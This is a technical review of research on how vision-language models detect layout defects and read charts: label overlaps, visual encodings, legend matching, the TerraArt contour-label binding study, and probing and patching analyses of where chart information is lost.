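Overlaps on application screens are often faults. Text may run over other text, a label may lose its last few letters, or one button may cover another. In *Proactive Detection of GUI Defects in Multi-Window Scenarios via Multimodal Reasoning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-32B to find such defects and tested it on 50 Android apps. The training set had only 164 examples, 18 of which showed overlapping text.

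These are the results for apps in split-screen mode or on folding phones. Precision is the share of reported defects that are real, and recall is the share of real defects that the model reports.

| Defect | Precision | Recall as published | Highest recall consistent with the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping text | 79.2% | 80.5% | 56.3% |
| Cut-off text | 74.2% | 72.0% | 51.1% |
| Widgets or text covering one another | 87.6% | 86.8% | 62.5% |

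The last column is recalculated because the published recall does not fit the paper's other numbers. The researchers found 1,526 text overlaps by hand in the split-screen and folding modes. The published recall of 80.5% is the model's 1,228 detections divided by that total, but the paper also states that only 859 of those detections came from these modes. If that is right, the model found at most 56.3% (859 / 1,526) of the overlaps there. The other two rows have the same problem.

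The model still reported more text overlaps than two older detectors, which found 887 and 995 on the same screenshots. The model did better on missing images, which require no judgement about overlap, with a precision of 89.7% and a published recall of 92.3%.

Along with each screenshot, the model received a list of the widgets on the screen with their text and coordinates, so it could have found some overlaps by comparing coordinates instead of from the image. Running it on the screenshots alone would show how much it relied on the list.

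Coordinates can also be misleading, because they describe the rectangle around each element. Suppose two round buttons each have a radius of 20 pixels, and the second is centred 30 pixels to the right of the first and 30 pixels below it. Their rectangles overlap, since each is 40 pixels wide and high. But the centres are √(30² + 30²) ≈ 42.4 pixels apart, so the buttons are 2.4 pixels apart.

Even a real overlap is not always a defect. Designers deliberately place notification badges on icons and floating buttons over lists. Zhang, Wang and colleagues included 30 normal screens in the training set partly so that the model would learn to tell intended overlaps from defects.

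### Charts that models draw themselves

An agent that writes plotting code may draw one label on top of another and not notice, because the code can still run without errors.

In *CHARTANNO*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to add annotations such as labels, arrows and highlights to 1,200 charts. The models received each chart's code and, in some runs, an image of the chart as well. Adding the image improved no model's score on any measure by more than 3%. One reason may be that the image showed the chart before the model had annotated it, so the model could not use it to check whether new labels overlapped old ones.

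The researchers used a program to measure where the new text overlapped other text or ran off the edge of the chart. They gave these measurements to GPT-5.4, which graded the charts, because earlier work had found that GPT-4V could not reliably spot such faults on its own. The measurements feed into a design score from 1 to 5 that also covers arrangement and emphasis, so the score does not show how often labels collided. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 4.2 when the instructions spelled out how to draw the annotations and 3.6 when they gave only the message to convey, which suggests that models do worse at layout when they have to plan it themselves.

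People make these mistakes too. Before the test, Chen, Shao and colleagues had to correct cut-off text and hidden labels in some of the published charts they collected.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *From Charts to Code*, scored model-made charts both by comparing the code with a correct version and by comparing the images. On tasks that involved editing a chart, Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.2 out of 100 for its code and 33.4 for the charts it produced. GPT-5.2 scored 75.7 and 33.0. (The abstract gives Gemini 3 Pro's scores as GPT-5.2's.)

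The code and image scores use different scales, so a code score twice as high does not mean the code is twice as good as the charts. Wrong colours and wrong data also lower the image score, so the results do not isolate overlaps. But they show that a grader can judge the code largely right but not the chart it draws. Checking only the code would therefore miss many visible faults.

An agent can catch more of them if it looks at the finished chart and judges from the image, which Claude Opus 4.7 failed to do with the countdown page.

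### Fonts, window size and drawing order

Even with the chart's data or code, an agent often can't tell whether two elements overlap, because that depends on things that aren't in the data or the code.

Window size is one of them. The two circles above, with centres 42 pixels apart, could be markers in a scatter plot. If the user narrows the window and the plot shrinks by 5%, the centres move to 39.9 pixels apart. Many charting libraries keep markers the same size when this happens, so each radius is still 20 pixels and the circles now overlap, even though the data have not changed.

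Fonts have a similar effect. Suppose the labels "Wednesday" and "Thursday" are centred under neighbouring bars whose centres are 55 pixels apart. If letters average 6 pixels wide, the labels are 54 and 48 pixels wide. Half of each label lies between the centres, so the two halves take up 51 pixels and leave a gap of 4. If the user's computer lacks that font and substitutes one whose letters average 7 pixels wide, the halves need 59.5 pixels and the labels overlap.

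In the Android study, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found 644 text overlaps when they ran 50 apps in full-screen mode and 1,526 when they ran the same apps in split-screen and folding modes. Cut-off texts rose from 1,242 to 3,528. Missing images increased only slightly, so a larger number of screenshots does not fully explain the rise in layout faults.

In a flat chart made with Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, the element drawn last covers the others. An agent can sometimes infer the drawing order from the code, but not from a table of the data. In a three-dimensional bar chart, which bars are in front also depends on the viewing angle. *Charts Are Beyond Pixels* could determine which bars were in front only after fixing that angle and drawing the chart. It also had to draw the flat charts to find out which elements overlapped, and it warns that other fonts or versions of Matplotlib may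 produce slightly different images.

An agent that can run the chart's code can use the same method, drawing the chart and then measuring the position of every label. This shows exactly whether labels overlap in the agent's own copy. But the user may have the chart open in a narrower window or with a different font, so the agent needs a screenshot of the user's screen to find out whether the labels overlap there.

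## Can models read a value from a mark and match each label to its line?

Vision-language models have become much better at estimating values from the marks in a chart, but even leading ones can attach a printed number to the wrong line. *TerraArt* (Kawakatsu, Ly and Takasu, November 2026) showed this with contour plots on which each number is printed on the line it labels. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 99% of the questions correctly when the number nearest the point in question belonged to that point's line, and 59% when it belonged to the next line out.

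A model makes a binding error when it attaches a number to the wrong line, and a perception error when it misjudges the height of a bar. The total score on a chart benchmark does not separate the two, so most of the evidence on each comes from specially drawn charts.

### Position, length, area, colour and shape

A chart shows each value through a visible property of a mark, called a visual encoding. A bar chart uses length, a scatter plot uses position, a bubble chart uses area, and a heat map uses the lightness of a colour. Hue and shape usually distinguish categories, such as red for one product and blue for another. Viewers read positions and lengths against an axis, but they need a legend to read areas and shades. The legend shows, for example, the size of a circle that represents 40.

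Mukherjee, Ren and colleagues built EncQA, published in August 2025, to test these encodings separately. It has 2,250 questions about 2,076 simple generated charts whose text does not reveal the answers. The questions cover six encodings, counting hue and lightness separately, and eight tasks, such as reading one value, finding the largest, computing an average and judging whether two variables are correlated. A numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the true value.

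The test covered nine models from 2024. These are the scores for reading one value, for the five models with detailed results:

| Encoding | GPT-4o | o1 | InternVL2-26B | Phi-3.5 Vision | Molmo-7B-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 34% | 72% | 64% | 64% |
| Position | 54% | 48% | 48% | 72% | 60% |
| Area | 20% | 14% | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Lightness | 16% | 16% | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Hue (counting) | 96% | 76% | 56% | 84% | 92% |
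| Shape (counting) | 96% | 80% | 48% | 64% | 88% |

The scores for area and lightness are very low. The values in these charts come from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, so answering "50" every time would be correct about 38% of the time. GPT-4o and o1 did no better than that even on bars.

Yet GPT-4o picked out the largest or smallest circle 96% of the time and the darkest or lightest every time. In 79% of the area questions, it listed exactly the circles above a given value, a task that requires the legend but less precision than estimating a value. GPT-4o could therefore distinguish sizes and shades and make some use of the legend, but its numerical estimates were too rough.

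Some models scored higher on the average of several areas than on a single area, even though the average requires reading all of them. InternVL2-26B, for instance, got 40% on the average and 10% on a single area. The 5% scoring margin may explain this. Averages of five values cluster more tightly around 50 than single values do, so a rough estimate is more likely to fall within the margin, and always answering "50" would be right about 74% of the time.

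Larger models often did no better. Among the InternVL2 models with 2, 8 and 26 billion parameters, performance improved little or not at all with size on many combinations of task and encoding, and gains rarely extended to all encodings. Phi-3.5 Vision, with 4.2 billion parameters, scored 55% on the whole benchmark, while InternVL2-26B scored 54%. The only comparisons within a model family are among the InternVL2 models and between the two sizes of GPT-4o, so they don't establish a general rule.

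Reasoning before answering helped mainly when a question combined counting with a further step. When asked for the average number of marks per colour, GPT-4o was correct 4% of the time, and o1, which reasons first, was correct 78% of the time. o1 had the best overall score, 73%.

### Scores of newer models

The reasoning questions in CharXiv, a benchmark of scientific figures, require a model to combine information from different parts of a chart. In May 2026, LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, listed Claude Mythos Preview at 93.2% on these questions, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 91.0% and the open model Kimi K2.6 at 86.7%.

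Memorisation probably explains little of this. According to *Section 6*, a summary of Anthropic's capability tests of Mythos Preview, the company found most of CharXiv's questions and answers in its training data. But the model scored 85.1% on new variants of the questions and 83.2% on the originals. (Both are lower than the leaderboard's 93.2%, so the test conditions must have differed.)

ChartMuseum (2025) separates textual questions, which a model can answer almost entirely from text, from visual ones, which are easiest to answer from the marks. Two other categories involve both text and marks. GPT-5 scored 88.6% on textual questions and 53.7% on visual ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.8% and 53.3%. People scored 98.2% on the visual questions and 93% overall.

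The leaderboard's newest models are from 2025, and later ones do much better. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 capabilities*, an article on the forum LessWrong, gives overall scores for Claude Mythos 5 of 85.9% without Python tools and 93.2% with them. (The article doesn't label these two scores, but this order fits its remark that the model improved on its predecessor mainly without tools.)

These totals don't separate visual from textual questions, but they do set a minimum for the score on visual questions. The 2025 category scores are consistent with the published totals if about 51% of the questions are visual. With that share, Mythos 5 without tools must have answered at least 72% of the visual questions correctly, even if every question it missed was visual. That is well above the 2025 scores.

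More specialised charts remain harder. Chartography has 100 tasks on charts such as candlestick charts and contour maps, and experts set a range of acceptable answers for each chart. Surge AI, which created the benchmark, lists Gemini 4 Argon at 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra at 71%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46.2%.

Models do much better at this with tools. In Anthropic's own test in September 2026, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% from the image alone and 86.2% when it could crop the image and run code on it. In Anthropic's July tests, the older Claude Opus 4.8 went from 17.0% to 75.0%. Code lets a model measure instead of estimating. If the axis has 0 at pixel row 400 and 100 at row 200, a bar that ends at row 276 has a value of (400 − 276) / 200 × 100 = 62. But the measurement doesn't help if the model measures the wrong bar.

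### Matching legend entries to marks

To find the right bar or line, a reader often has to match a name in the legend to a colour or pattern in the chart. *LegendBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) splits this process into steps and tests each one separately. To give the 2015 value for "Finance", for example, a model must find its colour in the legend, identify the marks with that colour, and read the value. Many questions then require a comparison or calculation.

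| Model | Reads the legend | Matches entry to mark | Reads the value | Gets every step right | Gives the new answer when the legend's mapping changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 84% | 78% | 52% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 86% | 69% | 62% | 29% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 75% | 48% | 31% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 77% | 61% | 58% | 21% | 31% |

All four models read legends better than they used them. Qwen3.5-27B lost the most at matching, and Gemini 2.5 Flash at reading the value.

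GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question in a sequence correctly 52% of the time, and the final reasoning question correctly 74% of the time. This gap doesn't suggest that its correct final answers came from a shortcut. A complete sequence usually has three or four questions. If mistakes at each step were unrelated, the model would get everything right in 57% of the three-question sequences and 45% of the four-question ones, and 52% falls between these rates.

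A further experiment did find a shortcut, which relies on the order of the legend. Suppose a chart has lines for "Email", "Phone" and "Chat", and the question is where "Phone" ranks by height at the right edge. Designers often list legend entries in the same order as the lines, so a model could answer with the entry's place in the legend. Zhang, Tang and colleagues rotated the legend entries and left everything else unchanged. Qwen3.5-27B answered 58% of such questions correctly when the legend order matched the ranking and 30% when it didn't. When the orders differed, 36% of its answers gave the entry's place in the legend.

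When the researchers removed just the legend entry that a question depended on, the same model declined to answer only 2% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 77% in the main test.

### Two numbers on a contour plot

Many charts and maps have no legend and print each label next to its line. A model can then take a different shortcut and attach the nearest number to whatever the question is about. TerraArt tests for this with contour plots, in which each line joins points of equal value, as on a hiking map. A closed line surrounds a peak or a pit.

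Each plot marks a point A and has numbers on only two lines, which are neighbouring rings around A. The question is whether the value at A is higher or lower than most of the values around it. If the inner ring is labelled 12 and the outer ring 10, the values rise towards A, so the answer is "higher".

Both numbers always sit on their own rings. In the control items, the inner ring's number is about 50 pixels from A and the outer ring's is at least 122 pixels away. The conflict items reverse this, with the outer ring's number close to A and the inner ring's number on a distant part of its own ring. Kawakatsu and colleagues also drew every plot a second time with different numbers on the same lines, which turned the peak into a pit:

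| Item | Number near A | Number far from A | Correct answer | Answer if the near number is taken for A's ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, peak | 12 (inner ring) | 10 (outer ring) | higher | higher |
| Conflict, peak | 10 (outer ring) | 12 (inner ring) | higher | lower |
| Control, pit | 10 (inner ring) | 12 (outer ring) | lower | lower |
| Conflict, pit | 12 (outer ring) | 10 (inner ring) | lower | higher |

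A model that always uses the nearest number would get every control item right and every conflict item wrong. One that always answers "higher" would score 50% on both.

There were 140 items of each kind. The results for the four commercial models and three of the ten open ones were:

| Model | Control | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 48% |
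| GPT-6 Luna | 82% | 21% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 73% | 29% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 70% | 21% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 24B | 66% | 35% |

The drop was statistically significant in all four commercial models and seven of the ten open ones. Two of the researchers answered a sample of the study's questions without seeing the answers and got 107 of 108 right, including every conflict item. They know the task better than a typical reader, but the result shows that the plots contain enough information to answer the questions.

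### Scores below chance

A model that guessed would get about 70 of the 140 conflict items right. It would get fewer than 60 right only about 4% of the time. GPT-6 Luna got 29 right. As with the reversed trends in bluffbench, guessing can't explain so many errors, but relying on the nearest number can.

Nine of the twelve open and GPT models scored below chance on the conflict items. Missing answers count as wrong, which lowers some of these scores. Qwen3.8 27B, for example, gave no final answer to 32 conflict items, but even on those it did answer, it was right only about 27% of the time.

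The scores of the strongest models are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48%, about what guessing would give. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75%, which could mean that it followed the nearest number on a quarter of the items or guessed on half of them. The inner ring's number is farther from A in the conflict items, so a model may fail to connect the two and guess. The position of the numbers clearly caused the errors, since the lines and values are the same as in the control items, but these scores don't show that the strongest models follow a fixed rule.

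Kawakatsu and colleagues found more direct evidence that distance matters for six open models. They kept the inner ring's number about 120 pixels from A and placed the competing number at 0.5 to 1.5 times that distance. Accuracy generally rose as the competing number moved away, from 20% to 62% for Qwen3.8 27B. The effect was similar when the competing number was two rings out instead of one, so the models were not simply following a line and switching to the adjacent one.

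### Ruling out misreading and low resolution

The models could mostly read the numbers. When asked only to copy them out, the open models got the distant number right in 76 to 94% of the conflict items and did no better on the near one. Even on items where a model had copied both numbers correctly, the drop in accuracy remained significant in seven of eight open models (Mistral-Small-3.2 fell from 77% to 30%), so these are mainly binding errors.

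A model might also have misread the question as a request for the number nearest A. The researchers tried a version that told the model to find the innermost closed line and the next one outward. The drop persisted in seven of eight models, but Mistral-Small-3.2's shrank from 31 points to 11, so the wording probably explains part of its result. In another test, they put blank boxes wherever the other arrangement had a number, so that the lines had the same gaps in both arrangements. The drop persisted in five of seven open models.

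To test whether the images were too small, the researchers enlarged them, and separately magnified only the area around A. The conflict scores of the three strongest models were:

| Model | Original | Enlarged 2× | Enlarged 3× | Magnified crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 84% | 81% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 75% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 63% | 67% | 81% |

Enlarging the image did not remove the drop in any of these models, or in the seven open models that had one. Kawakatsu and colleagues conclude that resolution alone doesn't explain the error. But doubling the image size raised these three scores by 14 to 25 points, so resolution is clearly part of the explanation for the strongest models.

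The crop solved the problem for GPT-6.1 Sol. It magnifies the plot as much as the threefold enlargement does but leaves out the lines far from A, so removing those lines may have helped more than the magnification. Both Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and the open models that had a drop on the original plots still had a drop on the crop.

### Other figures, and the excluded line charts

The open models made the same kind of error on other figures. The drop was significant in all seven models on scatter plots with printed group names, all five on contour maps of real Japanese terrain, four of five on weather charts with lines of equal pressure, and five of six on plots where the nearby number belonged to a closed curve that did not surround A.

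Line charts are the most relevant type for dashboards, but the study excludes them from its evidence. Each chart had black lines with a name next to each, and models had to say which of two named lines was higher at a marked position. Placing the wrong line's name near that position significantly lowered accuracy for seven of the ten models. However, that name was also one of the two possible answers, so a model might have chosen it merely because it was close to the mark. When the researchers replaced the name with a code that wasn't a possible answer, no model's accuracy dropped significantly.

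With the same replacement on scatter plots, only four models still had a significant drop, so part of the scatter-plot result may have the same cause. However, the replacement tests were less likely to detect a drop because they used only 40 pairs of charts of each type, compared with 70 in the original test on black line charts and 100 in the one on scatter plots. A practical fix for line charts is to print each name in the colour of its line, which brought most models close to 100% wherever the names were.

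### Eleven remedies without training

Kawakatsu and colleagues then tried to correct the error in the open models without further training. They tested seven image and prompt remedies on seven models and four tools on five:

| Remedy | Drop reduced | Drop kept | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the image | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Magnify the area around A | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| State that a number gives the value of the line it sits on | 0 | 7 | 0 |
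| Have the model first list each label with its line | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Give three worked examples | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Prescribe the steps | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Ask the model to check the order of the two values | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Zoom tool | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Tool that returns the printed numbers and their positions | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Code interpreter | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Tool that returns the value of the ring around a chosen point | 1 | 2 | 2 |

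No remedy removed the drop in any model. Many results are inconclusive because the remedy also lowered accuracy on the control items. This often happened because a model used up all its tool calls without answering.

Some remedies helped only with the control items. Worked examples raised Gemma-4 31B's control score from 73% to 90%, while its conflict score went from 29% to 25%. The model apparently got better at comparing two values but not at assigning them to rings.

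The last tool in the table returns the correct value of A's own ring, which should have made the task easy, but Gemma-4 31B made its first call near A on only 41 of 280 items. Even when the tool had returned the correct value, it was right on only 71% of the control items and 48% of the conflict items. Qwen3.8 27B nearly always queried the right point, and its conflict score rose from 21% to 57%, the largest gain from any remedy. Having the correct value in the context was not enough for these models to answer reliably, much as the correct description of the diamonds plot was not enough in Posit's test.

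The study did not test the prompts and tools on the commercial models. GPT-6.1 Sol's result with the crop suggests that stronger models might benefit more from a cropping tool.

### Training that did not transfer

Training removed the error on contour plots. The researchers fine-tuned two open models on 20,000 such plots, using either the answer alone or a written explanation that first assigned each number to its ring. These are the drops from control to conflict accuracy, in percentage points:

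| Model | Training | Contour plots | Pressure charts | Scatter plots | Terrain maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | None | 36 | 8 | 40 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Answers | 0 | −1 | 38 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Explanations | 5 | 1 | 42 | 30 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | None | 23 | 10 | 34 | 20 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Answers | −4 | 4 | 16 | 11 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Explanations | −1 | 7 | 38 | 13 |

The only significant improvement on an untrained type was GLM-4.6V-Flash's on scatter plots, after training on answers alone. Training on explanations did not transfer better than training on answers alone, although the explanations described the step the models were getting wrong. The pressure charts are weak evidence because both models had only a small drop there to begin with. The terrain maps are stronger evidence, since they are also contour plots, yet Qwen3.5 9B's drop on them grew after training.

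Zhang, Tang and colleagues report a more hopeful result for legends. After they trained Qwen3-8B on the kinds of questions it had found hardest, its score for matching legend entries to marks rose from 53% to 69% on new charts from the same generator. They say the gains also transfer to ChartQA, but the model's score there rose only from 83.8% to 84.3%, which is weak evidence of transfer.

### Planned and later analyses

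The TerraArt researchers fixed the questions, tests and analysis plan for each set of plots before any model answered the questions, although they had already shown the sets to Gemma-4 31B while checking the software. The plan covered the main comparison, the matched gaps, the crop and the other figure types. After seeing results, they made several additions, including both Claude models, the commercial models' scores on enlarged images, the count of scores below chance, the restriction to correctly copied numbers and the distance experiment.

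One planned criterion also failed, because it required at least two thirds of the ten open models to reliably answer conflict items the wrong way round and only six did. The researchers then excluded two models whose control results were not good enough for a decision, which made the count six of eight.

The late additions matter little where the effects are large. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 got 70 items right only in the control version and 2 only in the conflict version. The number of models below chance is less certain because some, such as InternVL3.5 38B at 42%, are near the threshold, and the count does not correct for testing twelve models.

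### How often is the nearest number the wrong one?

Kawakatsu and colleagues measured how common the misleading arrangement is by drawing contour maps of 400 random areas of Japan with Matplotlib's default label placement. Of the 10,000 points they sampled, 6,277 lay inside a labelled ring. For 78% of those 6,277, the nearest number was on a line other than the innermost labelled ring around the point.

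That figure covers many arrangements that TerraArt's main test does not. The nearest number belonged to the next labelled ring outward, as in the contour plots above, in only 5.6% of cases. Professional mapmakers may also place labels more carefully than Matplotlib does.

Misleading label placement also seems to do less harm on such maps. Only one of the ten open models did significantly worse on questions about 120 points with a misleading nearest number than on questions about 120 points without one. But overall accuracy was only 25 to 62%, so the maps may have been too difficult for label placement to affect many of these models.

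Deliberate label placement did affect accuracy on a more practical question, whether a trail drawn on a terrain map crossed the contour line at a given elevation. The researchers made two versions of each of 150 maps, with the same trail and terrain. In the first version, the number near the trail belonged to the line that the trail crossed, and in the second it belonged to the adjacent labelled line. Seven of the ten open models were 11 to 46 percentage points less accurate on the second version, with Gemma-4 31B falling from 83% to 37%.

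## Is the information lost in the image encoder or in the language model?

When a model misreads a chart, either its vision encoder failed to record the detail or its language model failed to use it. In the open models that researchers have examined internally, a language model failure is usually the better explanation. Nobody outside the companies that make the leading closed models can run the same tests on them.

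### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a fact can be read from a model's internal vectors. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an encoder's output records which of two bars is taller. They run the encoder on thousands of charts, save the vectors, and label each chart "left" or "right" for the taller bar. They then train the probe on this data without changing the model. The probe learns one weight for each number in a vector and outputs "left" if the weighted sum is above a threshold. The researcher then tests the probe on new charts.

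If the probe does well on new charts, the vectors contain information that correlates with the answer, but the model may not use it. If the probe fails, the information might still be there in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether copying vectors from one run of a model into another changes the answer. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) applied it in *Inside VLM Chart Reading* to pairs of bar charts that differ in the height of one bar. For example, the bar might stand for 20 in the first chart and 25 in the second. The researchers run the model on the second chart, but replace the vectors at certain image positions with those from the run on the first. If the answer moves towards 20, the copied vectors affect how the model reads the bar.

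They measure the effect as

R = (patched run − second run) / (first run − second run)

where each term is the log-probability of "20" minus that of "25" in that run. If this difference is +6 for the first chart, −6 for the second and +3 after patching, then R = 9/12 = 0.75.

Copying the vectors around the top of the bar, where the two charts differ, gave an average R of 0.78 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.94 in InternVL3.5-8B. Copying the vectors for the unchanged body of the bar gave 0.33 and 0.49, although the body covered more than twice as many image tokens.

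Unlike a probe, patching can show that certain vectors influence an answer, but it doesn't necessarily explain mistakes. Niu and colleagues used only charts that both models read correctly, so their results describe how bar reading works when it succeeds.

### What BlindTest's encoders recorded

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues probed two small models on two of the BlindTest tasks, judging whether circles overlap and counting how often two lines cross. They trained probes on the vectors just before and just after the layer that connects the encoder to the language model:

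| Model | Task | Probe before the connecting layer | Probe after it | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Vision | Line crossings | 99.5% | 99.6% | 33.1% |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | Two circles | 99.8% | 99.7% | 73.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | Line crossings | 100% | 100% | 37.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | Two circles | 100% | 100% | 83.6% |

Phi-3.5 Vision did no better on line crossings than guessing, which would get 33%, even though a weighted sum of its image encoder's output could be used to predict the answer almost perfectly. The layer connecting the encoder to the language model lost practically none of this information either.

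On these two tasks, the encoder recorded the relevant details even though it processed the image before the question was available. This result counts against the same researchers' suggestion that the errors arise because the encoder may miss those details without the question.

The comparison favours the probes, which were trained on thousands of labelled images for exactly one task. They also didn't always generalise. A probe trained on circles that barely overlap or barely miss each other scored 100% on circles with wider gaps and deeper overlaps, but a probe trained on those wider cases did poorly on the close ones. And because the probes go no further than the language model's input, they don't show whether the model loses the information or retains it without using it.

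A comparison of model sizes also suggests that the information is lost in the language model. LLaVA-OneVision with 72 billion parameters was much better than the 0.5-billion version at naming a circled letter, although the researchers report that both have the same image encoder.

### Locating points in a scatter plot

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) traced the information further, into the language model. Their benchmark, FUGU, has 3,968 questions about 768 scatter plots with 1 to 16 points. Each point has whole-number coordinates and a unique combination of colour and shape. The five tasks are to count the points, give one point's coordinates, calculate the distance between two points, find the highest or lowest value on an axis, and calculate the mean position.

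The three open models in the study answered 55 to 69% of the questions correctly. For all three, counting accuracy fell from 100% with one point to 0% with 16 points.

The researchers trained probes to recover the coordinates of each point from successive layers, and separately asked the models to list the coordinates:

| Model | Probe on the encoder | Probe on the language model | Coordinates listed correctly |
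|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 11B | 100% | Rises through the layers but stays below the encoder's level | 91% on the simplest plots, 20% on crowded ones |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 100% | Drops sharply and does not recover | 60% at best, 20% on crowded plots |
| InternVL3 14B | 100% | Stays relatively high | Near 100%, even on crowded plots |

In the model that listed coordinates best, the coordinates also remained readable in the language model. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the handoff between the encoder and the language model.

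Two details of the method weaken that conclusion. According to the paper's appendix, the encoder probe receives the vectors of all the patches in a fixed order, over two million numbers per image for LLaMA-3.2. The probe can locate a red square just by learning to recognize a patch that contains one, because the patch's place in the list gives its position. A score of 100% is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The language-model probe reads the vectors of the words in the prompt, so in LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 the coordinates could still be available at the image tokens, which it doesn't read.

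### Swapping points and supplying coordinates

Tartaglini and colleagues also used activation patching inside the encoders. They took two plots, copied the vectors at the points' positions from the first into the second, and checked whether the model then gave the first plot's answer. This always worked at the first layer, where it amounts to swapping the pixels. It worked less often in deeper layers, and copying a whole layer worked better than copying either the points' positions or all other positions. The encoder thus spreads information about a point over many image tokens. This information stayed more concentrated in InternVL3, which may be why that model's language component could use it better, though three models are too few to establish this.

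In the most practical experiment, which needed no access to the vectors, the researchers wrote the correct coordinates of every point at the start of the model's reasoning. Accuracy rose substantially for LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision, so wrong coordinates had caused many of their errors. InternVL3's accuracy changed little because its own coordinates were already nearly all correct. No model reached perfect accuracy. LLaMA-3.2 did no better on distances, where its answers were typically off by one, and the researchers suspect that it makes mistakes when calculating squares and square roots.

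Giving the models correct coordinates made all three worse at answering questions about the overall pattern in 16 to 128 points, such as how strong a correlation is or which cluster a point belongs to. A long list of numbers is apparently less useful than the picture for such questions.

Training on 100,000 examples raised the models' scores on a mix of both kinds of question from 54–67% to 78–86%. The remaining errors may reflect imperfect generalisation, since the models scored 98–99% on the training examples, but Tartaglini and colleagues see them as a sign of fundamental limits in the architecture. Stronger models also have much less trouble with these plots. In the position task, GPT-5 gave the right coordinates for every point, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 99.6%. GPT-5 still scored only 19.7% on the mean, which can hardly be because it misplaced the points. The study's limit of 1,000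 tokens per response may have cut its reasoning short.

### Why the contour plots gave a different result

TerraArt looked inside three open models and found much less. In its contour plots, a model has to match two printed numbers to two rings around a point A, and most models get this wrong when the outer ring's number is the one printed near A. Kawakatsu and colleagues trained probes for the correct answer and for the answer that results from assigning the nearest number to A's own ring.

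On these conflict items, probes on the image tokens recovered the correct answer at most 59% of the time, where chance is 50%. They recovered the nearest-number answer more accurately, with up to 86% over all items in Gemma-4 31B but at most 62% in the two Qwen models. At the position just before the model writes its answer, probes did no better than chance on the correct answer and reached 68 to 76% on the nearest-number answer.

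The second pair of results adds little, because a probe applied just before the answer mostly detects what the model is about to write. These models gave the nearest-number answer on about 70% of the conflict items they answered.

The weak result on the image tokens is compatible with the scatter plots, because the contour question is harder for a linear probe than locating a red square. The square's coordinates are a single fact about one place in the image, while the contour question combines several facts. Suppose the image tokens recorded whether the number near A is the larger of the two and whether it sits on the inner ring. The correct answer is "higher" if both are true or both are false, and "lower" otherwise. No weighted sum of those two facts gives the right answer in all four cases, so a linear probe would fail even though the tokens contain the information needed. The nearest-number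 answer depends only on the first fact, so it is easier to recover.

The probes were also trained on less data, at most 280 plots compared with 1,200 in the scatter-plot study. In models of this type, the image tokens usually come before the question, so their vectors can't depend on it. The encoder therefore won't necessarily compute the comparison needed to answer the question.

TerraArt's result therefore shows that the link between a number and its ring is not available in a simple form and that the language model fails to work it out. It doesn't show that the encoder lost the link. In two of the three models, the nearest-number answer became easier to recover during the first sentence of reasoning that connected the near number to A. The researchers point out that this shows when the error occurs but not what causes it.

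Niu and colleagues show more directly how a successful match happens. They swapped two entries in a bar chart's legend, which changes the answer, then copied in the original legend's vectors at an early layer. This restored the original answer almost completely, with R at 0.91 in InternVL3.5-8B and 0.97 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When they also reset the vectors of the series name in the question, at a deeper layer, to their values from the swapped chart, R fell to 0.70 and 0.54 respectively. Resetting the vectors of the category name or the bar made almost no difference. In these models, part of the legend's information therefore passes through the words of the question, so the language model does at least some of the matching.

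### How often is unused information to blame?

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of errors in which the model had the necessary information. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs, and probed the image tokens inside the language model whenever the answer was wrong. The probe found the right object and property in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

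A probe can detect something that isn't there, so the researchers also ran it on images altered to make the object harder to see. They used the results to correct for false detections and estimated that the shares were at least 77.5% and 61.0%. The correction depends on an assumption about how the probe behaves on altered images.

They then made the models attend more to the object in question. This corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found the information as when it had not, which is some evidence that the probe detects something the model could use. However, photographs of coloured objects are very different from charts, and both models are small by current standards.

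### Does long reasoning pull a model away from the image?

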